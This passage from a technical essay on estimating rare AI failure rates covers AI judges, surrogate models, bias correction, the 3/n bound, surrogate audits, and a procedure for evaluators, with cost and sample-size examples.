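Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a version for quantiles, which measures how often the surrogate puts a case on the wrong side of a given value and corrects its count of cases beyond that value. An insurer could in principle correct its one-in-200 loss this way, but a random set of 500 full runs would contain only two or three scenarios beyond that point. If the surrogate put one scenario in 1,000 on the wrong side, there would be a 61% chance that the 500 runs included none of these errors. Hursey and colleagues recommend testing many scenarios near the quantile, which makes better use of the runs.

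### Why an AI judge saves at most about half the labels

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that an uncorrected judge can rank models in exactly the reverse of their true order. Suppose the judge grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every model is right wherever the judge is right. A better model then gets a lower score, because it correctly answers more of the questions the judge gets wrong, and the judge marks those answers as errors.

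They then prove a limit on what any correction can achieve. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. If each verdict is simply right or wrong, and experts label a random sample, no unbiased method can be more precise than one that used only expert labels but had

1/(1 − ρ²)

times as many of them. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight reaches this limit when the judge's verdicts are plentiful, so a cleverer formula wouldn't help.

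If the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test succeeds, then ρ² is at most 0.5. Adding the judge's grades then helps no more than doubling the number of expert labels would, however many responses it grades. In experiments with exam questions and chatbot conversations, Dorner and colleagues usually found a smaller gain. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

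This condition is very demanding when failures are rare. In a safety test, the model succeeds when its response is safe. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, the judge has to agree with the experts on more than 99.99% of responses to avoid the limit. High agreement alone isn't enough, because a judge that called every response safe would agree with the experts 99.99% of the time and save no labels.

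A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model can save more expert labels. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε. In the example with 1,000 expert checks, the judge was wrong 4% of the time and the model 6%, so the limit was a factor of three. Some failures are easy to judge. For instance, a simple program can check whether a reply contains a secret password, even if the attack that extracts it is hard for the model to resist. The limit also assumes that the evaluator chooses cases for labelling uniformly at random, so active testing can sometimes beat it.

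*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's rates of correct and false alarms into the estimate. When failures are rare, small errors in these rates can badly distort the result. Suppose one response in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones. It will flag about 1.009% of all responses. If the evaluator believed the false alarm rate was 1.01% instead of 1%, the estimated rate of harm would be negative.

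### When the correction is zero

Suppose the surrogate predicts every case correctly except for one kind of failure, which occurs once in 10,000 cases and which it always misses. An evaluator does expensive runs on 300 random cases. The chance that none of them contains the failure is 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 97%. If none does, the measured error is zero, so the evaluator makes no correction.

In most of the other 3% of tests, the failure appears once, so the correction is 1/300, or 33 times the true rate. The estimate is right only on average over many tests, as with importance sampling from a poor stand-in.

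The usual confidence interval makes this worse. When all 300 measured errors are zero, their estimated variance is also zero, so the interval is far too narrow. The formula relies on a large-sample approximation, and 300 measurements are too few for it when the error occurs once in 10,000 cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that don't need this approximation, and an evaluator should use those here.

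The 3/n rule, used in earlier sections, gives a better answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

| Random runs | Chance of missing a one-in-10,000 failure | Upper limit if no run fails |
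|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 74% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.01% |

At HAL's average price, 300 agent runs cost about $550 and 30,000 cost about $55,000.

A surrogate can't greatly reduce the number of expensive runs needed to bound the failure rate unless there is some other reason to trust its "safe" labels. Suppose it flags 1% of a million queries. The evaluator tests 300 flagged queries and 300 of the rest, and finds 30 failures among the flagged ones and none among the others. The flagged queries then add about 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate, while the rest could add up to about 1 point, at 95% confidence. Testing more flagged queries would make the 0.1-point estimate more precise but wouldn't lower the 1-point bound.

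### Audits that expire

Ma and Zhao (2026) ask in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* how to check a surrogate used to pick the best of many candidates. Their candidates are settings and designs for machine-learning models. They had the true results for all 17,353 candidates, so they could tell exactly when a surrogate chose badly.

They first show that a high R-squared doesn't protect against this either. Suppose half of 1,000 candidates have a true value of 1 and the rest 0. A surrogate predicts every value perfectly except for one candidate with a true value of 0, for which it predicts 1.1. Its R-squared is 0.995, but that candidate has the highest prediction and so would be picked. More generally, picking the highest prediction favours candidates that the surrogate overestimates, and this effect tends to grow with the number of candidates.

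A developer who used a surrogate to choose the safest of many versions of a model would tend to overestimate how safe that version was. If 100 versions were equally risky, and the surrogate's errors were normal with a standard deviation of one point, the version that looked safest would on average look 2.5 points safer than it was.

Ma and Zhao advise auditors to "audit the workflow, not the distribution". An auditor draws a pool of candidates, uses the surrogate to select one, runs the expensive evaluation only on that one, and repeats this with new pools. By the 3/n rule, about 300 rounds without a bad selection show that fewer than 1% of the surrogate's selections are bad. With pools of 100, checking random candidates instead could take about 30,000 runs to give the same assurance, because the surrogate might select exactly the candidates it gets wrong.

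In one experiment, two surrogates built the same way overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. When they chose from pools of 1,000 candidates, one never made a bad choice and the other always did. Across 432 surrogates, the results of 120-round audits had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with how well the surrogates chose in use. R-squared had a rank correlation as low as 0.33 with the same outcome.

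When a surrogate passes an audit, it receives what Ma and Zhao call a licence. The licence covers one trained surrogate and one source of candidates, and it expires if either changes. The surrogate's own predictions can't renew the licence. Ma and Zhao prove that a search that counts predictions as measurements can certify the wrong candidate without running any real evaluations.

They tested renewal by applying surrogates fitted to results on one collection of images to two others. A new audit required 120 runs, the same as the original, and all 24 renewed licences held. Old licences often still held after small changes in the source of candidates, but a user can't normally measure how large a change has been.

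These results probably apply to AI evaluations in principle, but the licences in the renewal test allowed the surrogate's choice to fall short of the promised quality up to 20% of the time. That rate may be acceptable when looking for a good design, but not when clearing a dangerous model. The audit also has to check the kind of decision the surrogate is used for, so an evaluator who uses a surrogate to clear queries as safe must audit a sample of the cleared queries.

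Outdated audits are also a bigger problem for AI evaluators, because each new AI model changes what the surrogate has to predict and so calls for a new audit. Three hundred agent runs per release are affordable, but 300 human trials at $1.9 million each would cost $570 million.

### A procedure for an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator has a million queries, a cheap surrogate that scores them, and enough money for 1,000 expensive runs. Most of the evidence for the following steps comes from insurance, image classification and design problems rather than from tests of dangerous AI behaviour.

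1. Decide which failure rate would change the decision, and compare it with 3/n. A thousand random runs without a failure can only rule out rates above 0.3%. If one failure in 10,000 would matter, the evaluator needs more runs or another source of evidence.
2. Use 100 runs to search for failures, and reward variety as Bartlett and colleagues do. Leave these results out of the estimated rate, but add any new kind of failure to the surrogate's fitting set before going on.
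3. Score all the queries and spend 300 runs on those with the highest scores, drawn at random within that group. Compare the surrogate's ranking with the real results and widen the group if they disagree, as Dang and colleagues do. If the group keeps growing, stop using the surrogate.
4. Spend the remaining 600 runs on a random sample of the queries that the surrogate considers safe. The weights from active testing then allow the evaluator to combine both groups without bias.
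5. Correct the surrogate's average with its measured errors, and use an interval that is valid for small samples. If the surrogate is an AI judge no more accurate than the model, the result of Dorner and colleagues suggests planning for at most a doubling of the expert labels. If none of the 600 runs fails, report separately that up to 0.5% of the supposedly safe queries could still cause failures.
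6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new expensive runs whenever the surrogate, the AI model or the source of the queries changes. In Ma and Zhao's experiments, a surrogate's record did not carry over even to another one built by the same recipe.
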